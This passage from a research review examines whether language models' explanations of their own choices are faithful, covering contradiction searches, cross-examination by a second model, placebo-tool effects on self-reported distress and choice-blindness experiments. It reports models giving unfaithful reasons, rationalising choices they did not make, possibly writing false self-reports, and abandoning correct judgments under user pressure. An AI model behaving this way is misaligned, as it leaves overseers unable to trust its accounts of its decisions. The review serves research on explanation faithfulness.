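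It's less clear how much the reasons themselves differ. Many problems have several correct solutions, and Sun and colleagues describe low scores as divergence, not failure. They make no claim about whether the reasoning is faithful. The chains also matched worst at the step that states the answer, even though both answers were the same, which suggests that the scores partly reflect wording or layout.

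Banerjee and colleagues kept the question and the quotations from it in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic or Bengali and varied only the language of the explanation. When the explanation was in English, accuracy changed by no more than one percentage point, but the quotations changed. In one Hindi case, the model had to decide whether "it was raining, so she took an umbrella" implies that she used the umbrella because of the rain. It quoted the phrases about the rain and the umbrella when explaining in Hindi, but only the one about the rain when explaining in English. Hiding both phrases changed the answer, but hiding only the one about the rain did not.

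Across all 24 combinations of language, task and model, hiding the quoted words changed the answer less often when the explanation was in English. Equal accuracy does not guarantee the same answer on each case, so differences in the answers themselves may account for some of this gap. Both models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, are also far smaller than today's leading systems.

### A message that changes nothing

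Another way to test stability is to add text that should make no difference. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, applied this test to models' reports about themselves. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With each action, the model had to rate its state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

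The models could also call a tool described as clearing "accumulated state" and relieving "processing strain". The tool only returned the message "Processing state reset complete. System returned to baseline." The task stayed impossible, and none of the experiment's 200 runs succeeded.

After a model called the tool, its next distress rating was 1.17 points lower on average. The drop ranged from 0.38 for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, to 1.52 for Gemini. Models may call the tool when their ratings are unusually high, in which case the ratings would fall anyway. Szeider therefore ran a control in which the tool only reported that the system was operational. Ratings fell by between 0 and 0.57 points after models used this version, so the promise of relief seems to have had an additional effect.

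Szeider then varied the tool's description and its message separately. With the original description and a plainer message, ratings fell by 1.29 points, about as much as before. The original message with a plainer description had no effect on GPT-5.1, a smaller effect on Claude and Grok, and about the same effect on Gemini. The separation is imperfect because even the plainer texts mentioned a reset. In a further version, Szeider used the prompt to tell the models to ignore such language and report only on their progress. Ratings still fell for Gemini and Grok. Claude stopped using the tool altogether, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely to show whether its ratings fell.

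The models may have written false reports that fitted the story of a reset. Or the description may have changed something inside the models, which they then reported accurately, much as a patient can feel less pain after taking a placebo. Szeider's experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, but in both cases the ratings are poor evidence of how the task was going.

They are also only indirect evidence about the reasons for a choice, because a distress rating doesn't describe what produced a decision. A more direct test would be to add a line such as "Affordability module recalibrated" to a loan file, leave every figure unchanged, and check whether the model began to cite affordability. A change in the reasons would not by itself prove the explanation wrong. The model reads the added line, which may have influenced the decision, so a researcher would have to rule that out first.

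### Stability as a sign of confidence

Earlier work used repeated explanations to estimate how likely an answer was to be correct. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, had a model write several explanations *e*₁, ..., *e*ₙ for a multiple-choice question *q*. For each one, the model also estimated the probability ρᵢ that the explanation followed logically from the question. The confidence in an answer *a* is then a weighted average:

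confidence(*a*) = Σ ρᵢ *p*(*a* | *q*, *e*ᵢ) / Σ ρᵢ

Here *p*(*a* | *q*, *e*ᵢ) is the probability that the model outputs answer *a* given question *q* and explanation *e*ᵢ. Confidence is high when the explanations that follow from the question all lead to the same answer.

Becker and Soatto tested the method on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with five explanations per question. They measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. With GPT-4, the method averaged 0.86 over five sets of questions, compared with 0.80 for the best alternative, which counted how often the model repeated its answer. With GPT-3.5, the gain was only about 0.01. The method was no better than the alternatives at producing confidence figures that matched the share of correct answers.

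The formula compares explanations only by the answers they lead to, so five explanations that cite entirely different factors can still give a confidence near 1. Stable answers can also be wrong. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models had to pick out genes that met a statistical threshold, and they usually returned the same list when asked again. Some of those lists shared no genes with the results of DESeq2, a statistical program for this kind of analysis.

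## Do the reasons given in one case contradict those given in another?

Different reasons for a choice can all be true unless they contradict each other. In *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) call two explanations inconsistent if they make contradictory arguments about the cases they explain. They imagine a model that answers questions about images. Asked whether there is an animal in an image, the model says yes, because there is a dog, but when asked whether it can see a husky in the same image, it says no, because there is no dog.

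The two answers are compatible, since an image can contain an animal but no husky. Only the reasons conflict, so checking the answers alone would miss the problem.

The reasons conflict only because the image is the same. Camburu and colleagues therefore divide each input into a context that stays fixed (the image) and a part that varies (the question). Some statements, such as "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person", conflict whatever the input. Reasons can also conflict through what they imply. Suppose a recommender system rejects one film for a user "because it is a horror movie" and recommends another to the same user for the same reason. The first reason implies that the user dislikes horror and the second that the user likes it, yet the two would get a perfect score on any measure of similarity.

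A contradiction means the model explained itself unfaithfully or made a faulty decision in at least one of the cases, but it doesn't show which.

### Searching for contradictions

Camburu and colleagues looked for contradictions in an early neural network that did natural language inference on pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The network wrote an explanation, and a separate component chose the label (entailment, contradiction or neither) from the explanation alone. The researchers kept each premise fixed and searched for a new hypothesis that would make the network contradict itself:

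1. They trained a second network to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to the hypothesis that might have produced that explanation.
2. For each of the original network's explanations, they generated a list of statements meant to contradict it. They did this by deleting "not" or by moving the explanation's key terms into a sentence pattern typical of another label.
3. They gave each statement to the backwards network, which proposed a hypothesis.
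4. They gave that hypothesis to the original network and checked whether its new explanation matched a statement on the list word for word.

In one case, the premise described a man snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the network predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the hypothesis "The guy is outside", which the search found, it predicted contradiction and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

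The search produced 1,044 contradictory pairs from 9,824 test cases, or 540 after the researchers removed duplicates. Of 100 pairs they checked by hand, 82 used a realistic hypothesis. Most of the others repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." At a rate of 82%, about 443 of the 540 pairs would be realistic, which is 4.51% of the number of test cases.

This figure is the search's success rate, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would meet a contradiction. The researchers themselves also read explanations, including those for the first 50 test cases and all 16 that mentioned snowboarding, and found no contradictions.

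Some of the pairs may not be contradictory. The paper's full list of what the method generates from "Dog is a type of animal" includes "dog is not the same as animal", and both statements are true. The manual check covered whether the new hypotheses were realistic, so it might not have caught such pairs.

*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) made the search much faster by replacing the sentence patterns with simpler edits: adding or removing "not", swapping an adjective or adverb for its opposite, and replacing the last noun with an unrelated one. The opposites and unrelated nouns came from ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge. On WT5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, the new search found contradictions for 12.88% of the inference test cases in 40 minutes. The original method found them for 2.19% and took ten days, mainly because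 it had to try 24 million candidate statements instead of 88,000.

Jang and colleagues also concluded that models with better explanations don't necessarily contradict themselves less. On a set of common-sense questions, people rated WT5-base's explanations above those of another model, CAGE (0.55 against 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the search found contradictions for 0.95% of WT5-base's test cases and 0.42% of CAGE's. On the inference task, however, a model called NILE had both the better-rated explanations (0.80 against 0.76) and far fewer contradictions (3.13% against 12.88%). These are too few models to establish a relationship in either direction.

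Many of the contradictions involved simple facts. WT5-base generated an explanation stating that a dirt bike is a motorbike in one case and that it isn't in another. Jang and colleagues therefore added relevant facts from ConceptNet to each input, such as "dirt bike is a motorcycle", which needs no finetuning on consistent explanations. With the added facts, the search no longer found a contradiction in 58% of the cases where it had found one before. But new contradictions appeared elsewhere, and the overall rate for WT5-base fell only from 12.88% to 11.45%.

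These are historical results about small models that researchers had trained to produce one-sentence explanations for one or two tasks.

### Questions from a second model

A general-purpose language model can answer questions about what it has just said, so another model can question it. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on the cross-examination of court witnesses. One model, the examinee, makes a factual claim. The examiner asks questions about the claim and can ask follow-up questions for up to five turns. The examiner then decides whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both roles with different prompts.

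In one example, the examinee claimed that the Greek god of marriage was Hera. When the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, the examinee named Hymenaeus and described Hera as the goddess of marriage. The examiner rejected the claim.

Cohen and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and the small open model Llama-7B on four sets of factual questions. The best result came from having ChatGPT examine its own claims three times and taking the majority verdict. It caught 84% of its false claims, and 87% of the claims it rejected were false. When asked whether it was sure, ChatGPT caught only 36% of the false claims in the same set.

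The paper credits part of this success to the follow-up questions, because scores dropped without them. For GPT-3 on one set of questions, the score fell from 78.0 to 68.3 on a measure that combines the two percentages above. However, the 78.0 came from taking the majority result of three examinations. A single examination with follow-up questions scored 68.5, so the repetition may have mattered more than the follow-ups.

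An examiner that relies on contradictions will miss a false claim if the examinee's other answers agree with it. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six, and repeated the claim when the examiner asked. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations, and in about 80% of those where the examiner had accepted a false claim, the examinee had also given false answers to the examiner's questions. They suggest that the model may have learned many false facts that are consistent with one another.

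The method tests claims about the world, which researchers can check against a reference answer, but there is usually no such answer for claims about why a model made a choice.

### Turning an explanation into yes-or-no questions

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to explanations. The system takes a multiple-choice question and the target model's answer and explanation. It then writes yes-or-no questions about the explanation and works out how the target model would answer them if it were consistent.

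One example describes a charity dinner where a Jewish person was donating items for auction and a Sikh person was handing out flyers about a cause. The question is "Who is giving?" The target model explained that the Jewish person was giving items and the Sikh person was giving information, and then chose the Sikh person.

The system first breaks the question and the explanation into triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. For example, "the Sikh person was giving information" becomes [Sikh person, was, giving information]. Either a language model or a conventional text-analysis program can do this.

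It then looks for four patterns in the triples, in a fixed order of priority:

| Pattern | Triples in the example | What the follow-up asks | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path: a triple from the question ends where one from the explanation begins | [Jewish person, was, donating items], [donating items, is, giving items] | If the Jewish person donated items, does it follow that this person is giving items? | Yes |
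| Branch: the question and the explanation each have a triple about the same person | [Sikh person, was, handing out flyers], [Sikh person, was, giving information] | Does handing out flyers amount to giving information in the Sikh person's case? | Yes |
| Explanation statement: one triple from the explanation | [donating items, is, giving] | Is donating items giving? | No |
| Question statement: one triple from the question | [Sikh person, was, handing out flyers] | Is a Sikh person who was handing out flyers giving? | Yes |

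A language model turns the selected triples into a question. The system derives the expected answer from the pattern and whether the triples contain a negation. It then asks the target model the question and reports an inconsistency if the reply differs from the expected answer.

Villa and colleagues tested the system on 20 starter questions from BBQ, a collection of questions designed to reveal social bias. Three people graded each follow-up question from 0 to 4. A question scored 1 if it was coherent English, 2 if it was also a yes-or-no question, 3 if an answer to it could also contradict the explanation, and 4 if the expected answer was also right.

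The best version of the system used Llama-3 both to extract the triples and to write two questions per explanation. At least two graders gave full marks to 45.0% of its attempts, while 30.0% failed to produce a question or an expected answer. The best method that used only a language model, with no triples or patterns, got full marks for 38.3% of its attempts and failed on 6.7%. Villa and colleagues consider failures the smaller problem, because software can detect and discard them. Excluding failures, about 64% of the system's questions and 41% of the language model's got full marks.

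The gap between 45.0% (about 18 of 40 attempts) and 38.3% (about 23 of 60) is small for a test of this size. The averages over all the versions the researchers tried are better evidence for the pipeline. About 31% of its attempts got full marks, compared with 20% for the language model alone.

The grades measure the quality of the questions, not how often the target model contradicted itself or whether its explanations were faithful. The target model was Flan-UL2, an open Google model that was already old when the paper came out, and its longest explanations had four sentences. The best systems wrote better questions when explanations had more sentences, so they might do better with the longer explanations that current models produce, but the experiment didn't test this.

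### Contradictions that aren't real

A wrong expected answer makes a consistent model look inconsistent. In an example from the graders' instructions, a gay couple was discussing schools for the child they hoped to adopt while a straight couple argued, and the question was which couple would be unfit parents. The target model picked the straight couple and said that the gay couple, who were discussing schools, would be better and happier parents. The follow-up question was "Does discussing schools for a child mean a couple would be better parents?", and the expected answer was no.

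The system would report a contradiction if the model answered yes, which agrees with its explanation, and would report consistency if the model answered no, which contradicts its explanation.

The charity dinner example has the same flaw. The system's expected answers are yes to whether donating items implies giving items, but no to whether donating items is giving. A target model that answers yes to both questions is consistent, but would still fail one of them.

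The graders found few such errors in the pipeline's questions. When the language model only wrote the questions, an average of about 3% of attempts were good questions with a wrong expected answer, and almost none were when it also extracted the triples. When the language model worked alone, about 9% of attempts had this error and 20% got full marks, so roughly three in ten of its otherwise valid questions had the wrong expected answer.

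The prompt may have caused some of these errors. It included solved examples for the language model to imitate. In one, the explanation said that having to retake classes suggests that someone struggled academically, but when the follow-up question asked whether retaking classes suggests this, the expected answer was "no". That mistake may also have made the pipeline look better by comparison.

An error rate this high matters most when real contradictions are rare. Suppose an examiner asks 100 valid questions but expects the wrong answer to 30 of them, and the target model contradicts its explanation 5% of the time. The examiner will report about 32 contradictions, of which only three or four are real.

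Other automatic rules can cause similar problems. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small open models choose between candidates and explain which one they had ruled out. An early rule for reading the replies recorded the rejected candidate as the model's choice in 17.1% of the replies whose correct reading could be determined. This error would have turned four statistically significant results into six. Rastogi found it by checking the rule against the replies. Researchers can check contradictions the same way, by reading a sample of the pairs their system flags.

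Even a question correctly derived from an explanation can test a broader claim than the explanation made. Suppose a model says it refused a loan because the applicant had just changed jobs. If a second model asks whether changing jobs means that a bank should refuse a loan, the first can say no without contradicting itself, because the new job may have mattered only in combination with a large debt. Reasons usually apply to a particular case, and a yes-or-no question can easily turn them into general rules.

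Two statements that seem contradictory may both be true once someone supplies a missing detail. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* tests whether language models can come up with such details. In the 2026 paper, small models sometimes just repeated phrases from the two statements or wrote fluent text that didn't address the conflict. A model that is good at this task could help weed out false contradictions, but it could also explain away real ones, because almost any two statements can be reconciled with enough imagination. A reasonable compromise is to accept a reconciliation only if it relies on something in the cases or the explanations.

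### Follow-up questions for newer models

Much of the recent work on newer models checks the consistency of their answers rather than their explanations. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, wrote 390 case files on topics like scheduling and access control, each with five to eight linked questions. For each question, the model had to say whether the facts in the file entailed a statement, contradicted it or left it open.

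Their method translates the file and each answer into formal logic. If φ(*P*) stands for the facts in the file and ψ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) for what the model commits itself to by giving answer *a*ᵢ to question *q*ᵢ, the answers are consistent when all of these can be true together:

φ(*P*) ∧ ψ(*q*₁, *a*₁) ∧ ... ∧ ψ(*q*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

A program called a solver checks whether this is possible. If not, it identifies a set of answers that conflict, and the language model revises one or more of them. With these revisions, the share of question sets with fully consistent answers rose from 0.56 to 0.94. The share of "unknown" answers, which can't contradict other answers, hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from answering "unknown" more often.

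The same approach could expose contradictions between explanations that comparing them in pairs would miss. Suppose a model refuses a loan. In reply to separate questions, it says that it refuses applicants only for low income or high debt, that this applicant's income was high enough, and that the debt was acceptable. Any two of those statements are compatible with the refusal, but all three together are not. However, a researcher would first have to translate free-text reasons into logic, and a mistake in translation would create a false contradiction, just as a wrong expected answer does. Salla and colleagues had a much easier task because each answer was one of three labels.

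*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) covers nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5. After a model answered a factual question correctly, the researchers sent it a series of follow-up messages to see whether it would keep its answer. The messages came in the same conversation, so a model might have changed its answer simply because someone challenged it.

The choice of follow-up questions also affects the results. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had two language models predict how a target model would answer follow-up questions. When the follow-ups included extra background facts, the stronger predictor got 62.7% of the answers right without seeing an explanation, and the weaker one got 40.5%. If a predictor can guess the answer without the explanation, a reply that matches the expected answer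 is little evidence that the model followed the reasons it gave.

A simpler check is to compare an explanation with the case it describes. When Rastogi's models rejected a candidate, the reason given was often that its profile lacked a particular fact, such as a date of death. In about 32% of the rejections that named a missing fact, the profile did contain it. This check doesn't need a second explanation or a second model. However, the models in the experiment were small.

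*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests 15 frontier models on pairs of questions whose answers could contradict each other. For example, a model that says A is larger than B shouldn't also say that B is larger than A. The paper argues that models often favour an answer because of how the question is phrased and then produce reasoning to support it. It also considers whether the models recalled different facts each time, but concludes that the evidence favours the first explanation.

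Models can also reach opposite answers without stating contradictory facts. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) finds that when models changed their answer to a question, the steps in their chains of thought often stayed much the same. In one pair, both chains listed the same three facts about a person: Japanese astronomer, Comet Ikeya-Seki, guitar teacher. They differed only in the final step, where the model said what its answer was based on. GPT-4o was an exception, as its reasoning changed with its answers. For the other models, comparing only the stated facts would reveal no contradiction.

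## What does agreement between explanations show about faithfulness?

A model can give the same unfaithful explanation every time, and it can contradict itself while describing each of its choices accurately. The table gives an example of each, in which a model refuses the same loan application twice and explains each refusal.

| | The explanations agree | The explanations contradict each other |
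|---|---|---|
| Both are faithful | High debt led to both refusals, and the model cites high debt both times. | In one run, the model misreads a debt of $9,000 as $90,000 and refuses because of high debt. In the other, it reads the figure correctly and refuses because of low income, adding that the debt is small. |
| At least one is unfaithful | The applicant's zip code led to both refusals, but the model cites high debt both times. | The zip code led to both refusals, but the model cites high debt in one run, and low income and a small debt in the other. |

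An analyst can see which column a pair of explanations belongs in, but not which row.

### Does a contradiction prove unfaithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency a "necessary, but not sufficient" test for faithfulness. If it is necessary, at least one explanation in every contradictory pair is unfaithful, and the top right cell of the table should be empty. Camburu and colleagues point out that their dog and husky example could belong there. The model may have detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, even though one is wrong about the image.

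Part of the conflict comes from terminology. Parcalabescu and Frank apply "self-consistency" to a family of tests, including some that check whether a model's answer changes when a researcher edits the question, whereas Camburu and colleagues compare two explanations directly. Even when a test compares two explanations, the claim that consistency is necessary for faithfulness needs an extra premise.

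A faithful explanation is true of the process that produced the choice it explains. Two contradictory explanations can't both be true of the same process, but they can both be faithful if different processes produced the two choices. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one explanation is unfaithful only if the same process produced both choices. "Process" here means whatever the explanation describes, such as which facts the model took from the application and how much weight it gave them. The process can differ between two runs even when the model's parameters stay the same.

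Two contradictory explanations of the same decision can't both be faithful if the same computation produced the decision each time. Whether it did depends largely on how the analyst asks the question. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that in a standard language model with fixed parameters, the text so far determines the score of every possible next token. Chance enters only when the system picks one of them. So if the model states its decision before any reasoning, and the analyst repeats the question word for word, the computation that leads to the decision is the same each time, apart from small numerical differences between runs.

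This guarantee disappears if the model reasons in writing before it decides, because the reasoning can differ from run to run. The model in the table could misread the debt once and read it correctly the next time. Rewording the question or asking about a related case also changes the input. A contradiction is therefore strongest as evidence when researchers repeat the exact question and the model gives its decision first. This is the simplest test, but researchers have rarely run it on current models.

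The same reasoning applies when the decision changes. Suppose the scores give refusal a probability of 60% and approval 40%. The model refuses the loan in one run, citing the debt, and approves it in another, citing the steady income. Each explanation may correctly describe what favoured that option, but neither explains why the decisions differed, because the random draw determined that.

Agreement is weaker evidence than contradiction, even when the explanations concern the same process. Parcalabescu and Frank note that a model might use different inner workings to produce its answer and its explanation, possibly with no shared parameters. Its explanations could then be consistent without describing how it reached the answer. They also regard any favourable verdict on a single explanation as provisional, because the researcher may not have found the edit that exposes an inconsistency. They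 compare this kind of testing to a police officer questioning a suspect for hours. As a precedent, they note that researchers took some time to realise that natural language inference systems could give correct answers without seeing the premise.

### The assumptions behind consistency tests

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness. In their July 2026 position paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that none of the three holds for language models that explain themselves.

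| Assumption | How a test uses it | Objection for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Model assumption: two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way | A method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently although they make the same decisions | The same model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input |
| Prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar | A method is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs with similar outputs differently | Removing a comma can change the output, so inputs that look similar to people may not be similar for the model |
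| Linearity assumption: some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently | Deleting the parts that an explanation ranks highest should change the decision | The model may answer from what it learned in training and ignore the input |

Comparing a model's explanations across runs or similar cases relies mainly on the prediction assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it. One suitable pair of cases is enough to disprove faithfulness, but proving it would require checking very many cases, or even every possible input.

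But the assumption can fail even when a system's explanations are accurate. Suppose a bank's program refuses anyone with debts above $20,000 or an income below $25,000. One applicant owes $20,100 and earns $25,100, and another owes $19,900 and earns $24,900. The two applications are almost identical, but the program refuses the first because of debt and the second because of income. If it reported these reasons accurately, it would fail the test.

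The objections of Herrewijnen and colleagues vary in strength. Much of the variation between runs comes from the random choice of tokens, and a researcher with access to the model's probabilities can compare those instead. They also cite evidence that models that predict about equally well can explain their decisions very differently. However, two models can be right equally often and still disagree on many cases, so this evidence doesn't directly contradict the model assumption.

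Sensitivity to the prompt is a more serious problem for consistency tests, although it doesn't refute the prediction assumption either. If removing a comma changes the decision, the assumption implies that the reasoning changed too. The researcher was wrong to judge the two inputs similar. This matters most when the decision stays the same, because the researcher then has no sign that the edit may have changed how the model reached that decision.

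Herrewijnen and colleagues argue against the linearity assumption by citing models that still predict a text's sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses it. They also say this behaviour can be evidence of unfaithfulness, since the explanation named words that the prediction didn't depend on. By their account, then, we can learn something about an explanation from a test even when the model doesn't use its input.

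Given these problems, Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to look beyond faithfulness to whether explanations are actionable, meaning whether they help people make better decisions. A doctor, for instance, could treat a model's explanation as an argument for a diagnosis and judge it on the medical evidence, without asking whether it describes how the model works. This is a sensible use of a questionable explanation, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know why the model decided as it did, such as a developer looking for the cause of an error. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves say that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

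### How much should agreement raise confidence?

Agreement can still be evidence of faithfulness without proving it. How strong the evidence is depends on how often unfaithful explanations agree too.

Suppose half of a model's explanations are faithful, and a faithful explanation gives the same reasons again 90% of the time. If *F* stands for a faithful explanation, *U* for an unfaithful one and *A* for agreement between two runs, Bayes' rule gives the probability that an explanation is faithful once it has repeated:

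P(*F* | *A*) = P(*A* | *F*) P(*F*) / [P(*A* | *F*) P(*F*) + P(*A* | *U*) P(*U*)]

If an explanation starts with a 0.5 probability of being faithful, and faithful explanations repeat 90% of the time, the effect of agreement depends on how often unfaithful explanations repeat. If they repeat 80% of the time, the probability that a repeated explanation is faithful is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 0.53, barely above the starting probability. If unfaithful explanations repeat only 30% of the time, it is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75.

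| How often unfaithful explanations repeat | Probability of faithfulness after agreement | Probability of faithfulness after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.67 |

When faithful and unfaithful explanations both repeat 90% of the time, agreement leaves the probability at 0.50. In the last row, agreement makes an explanation slightly less likely to be faithful. This could happen if a model's unfaithful explanations cite debt for every refusal, whatever the real cause, while its faithful explanations name different reasons from a long list of true ones.

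Asking more times may not help. If every repetition were independent, ten agreements in the 80% case would raise the probability to 0.76. But an unfaithful explanation that comes from a fixed idea about why banks refuse loans will probably recur every time. If each explanation either always repeats or never does, agreements after the first add no evidence, and the probability stays at 0.53.

Estimating these rates for a real model requires explanations already known to be unfaithful. Psychologists have found ways to get such explanations from people.

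### How people explain their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people failed to report what had influenced them. In the best-known one, which *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises, people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they cited differences between the stockings. The model that picks the first financial advisor in a list and cites the client's goals would be making the same mistake.

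According to Nisbett and Wilson, people asked about their reasons often don't observe the process behind their choice. They use theories they already hold to judge which causes would plausibly lead to such a choice. Their reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and seems plausible, and inaccurate otherwise. If that is right, unfaithful explanations should often agree, because the same theory leads to the same reasons each time. If a model kept giving an implausible reason, such as an advisor's position in a list, the agreement would be more informative, because general ideas about good advice wouldn't suggest that reason.

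People's accounts can also be consistent because they misremember what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and came to agree more with what they had written. When asked what their opinions had been a week earlier, they reported their new ones.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical readings of the stockings experiment misidentify what people were supposed to be introspecting about. The experiment also reveals the effect of position only across a group, so it can't show that position decided any particular person's choice.

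In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

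People noticed the swap immediately in 13% of 354 trials. Including the trials where they mentioned it later, they detected no more than 26% of the swaps. Johansson and colleagues call this failure to notice "choice blindness". People's explanations for swapped faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for their real choices.

Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, so their reasons couldn't have produced the original choice. Others cited features of the face they had actually chosen, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn. Johansson and colleagues count these reports as truthful. The reports show that some trace of the original choice survived, but people may not have chosen the face because of the smile.

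The effect extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), people chose between jams or teas, then sampled what was supposed to be their choice again and explained it. They noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Wu found a similar effect when 50 people compared chatbot responses and missed 91% of 200 swaps.

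These experiments show that people can fluently explain choices they didn't make, but they don't show that ordinary explanations are usually invented. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility as a radical reading of their results and draw no conclusion about the mechanism.

### Telling a model that it chose something else

Wu also tested 15 language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model compared 200 pairs of chatbot responses, picked the better response in each pair and gave its reasons. Wu then continued the conversation in one of three ways:

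- In the choice blindness condition, the next message calmly stated that the model had preferred the other response and asked it to elaborate.
- In the control condition, the message had the same wording but named the response that the model had really chosen.
- In the pressure condition, the message named the real choice, said that the other response was much better, and urged the model to reconsider.

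Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Under pressure, the median model switched to the other response in 91.4% of trials. This median covers 13 models because a coding error mixed the two manipulations for the remaining two models.

A model in this experiment could reread its earlier choice and reasons, unlike a person holding a photograph. Wu therefore ran another version in which the model first gave only its choice. DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting false statements rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, although the paper's abstract presents a rise from near zero to over 50% as if it were the general result. Six models still detected almost every false statement without earlier reasons to reread.

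When a model accepts the false statement, its new reasons can contradict its old ones. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 rejected Response A as unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, it praised the same response as focused and clear. This was the only such case in 100 trials, but it shows that a model can produce reasons to suit whichever choice it is told it made.

However, acceptance isn't always a false report about the past. In the follow-up message, the user asked what made the other response stronger, so a model could have taken this as a request to argue for that response. In the pressure condition, the user openly asked for a new decision. A model that switched may have been too compliant, but it didn't necessarily misdescribe its first choice.

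Detecting the false statement is no evidence of faithfulness either. A model can pass just by reading the conversation to see which response it picked, even if the reasons it originally gave were entirely unfaithful.

### Explaining a choice made by chance

Shkolnikov's experiment removes the original reasons. Two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, received ten numbered options and an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The experiment's software wrote "DONE" for them, so the text up to that point was the same in every run. The text determines the model's state, so no run could contain a secret choice that another run lacked.

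When Shkolnikov then asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models assigned about 99.9% probability to that answer, so they could retain a secret choice once it was in the text.

In another version, the system randomly drew an option according to the model's probabilities and added it to the conversation. The model's later answers favoured that option in about 99% of cases, and its explanations matched it too. Two runs could start from the same state, draw options 3 and 7 by chance, and each produce an explanation. The explanation for option 3 might describe something that made it attractive to the model, but it couldn't explain why that run ended with 3 and the other with 7.

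Shkolnikov also ran a control in which the prompt supplied both the choice and a reason for it (the option was even-numbered). When asked to explain the choice, the models gave that reason, so they don't always invent a new explanation when a suitable one is already in the text. A model that writes out its reasoning before choosing can likewise repeat it later, so a match between the reasoning and the explanation won't show whether the reasoning produced the choice.

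The experiment is less informative about decisions that depend on evidence, because picking one of ten arbitrary options gives a model little to reason about, whereas a loan application contains facts that could have determined the outcome. The scoring also measured only which choice each explanation defended, without testing whether the reason was false. Each explanation had to begin "I chose index N because", and the scoring rule extracted the number.

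An analyst could adapt the design to loans by writing "refused" into the model's answer in some runs and "approved" in others, then asking it to explain the decision. If the model called the same income too low after a refusal and sufficient after an approval, its judgment of the income would depend on the decision. Comparing only runs with the same decision would miss this, because the model could call the income too low after every refusal and appear consistent.

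## Does an explanation draw on the same parts of the input as the answer?

A model may refuse a loan mostly because of the applicant's debt, while the wording of its explanation depends mostly on the applicant's age. Comparing the attributions for the answer and the explanation can reveal this mismatch, even if the model gives the same explanation in every run.

Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, ran an early form of this comparison on models built from T5, an older Google language model. They hid the input words that contributed most to a model's explanation and checked whether its answers became less accurate. They also hid the words that contributed most to the answer and checked whether the explanation got worse. A clear difference from hiding random words, in either direction, counted as agreement. The models showed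 agreement on every dataset. Hiding the words most important to the explanation lowered accuracy, but by less than hiding the words most important to the answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that the threshold for passing was loose and some design choices lacked justification. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, gives each explanation a score between −1 and 1 instead of a pass or fail.

### Dividing a prediction among the words

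CC-SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the members are the input tokens, and the winnings are the probability the model assigns to its output.

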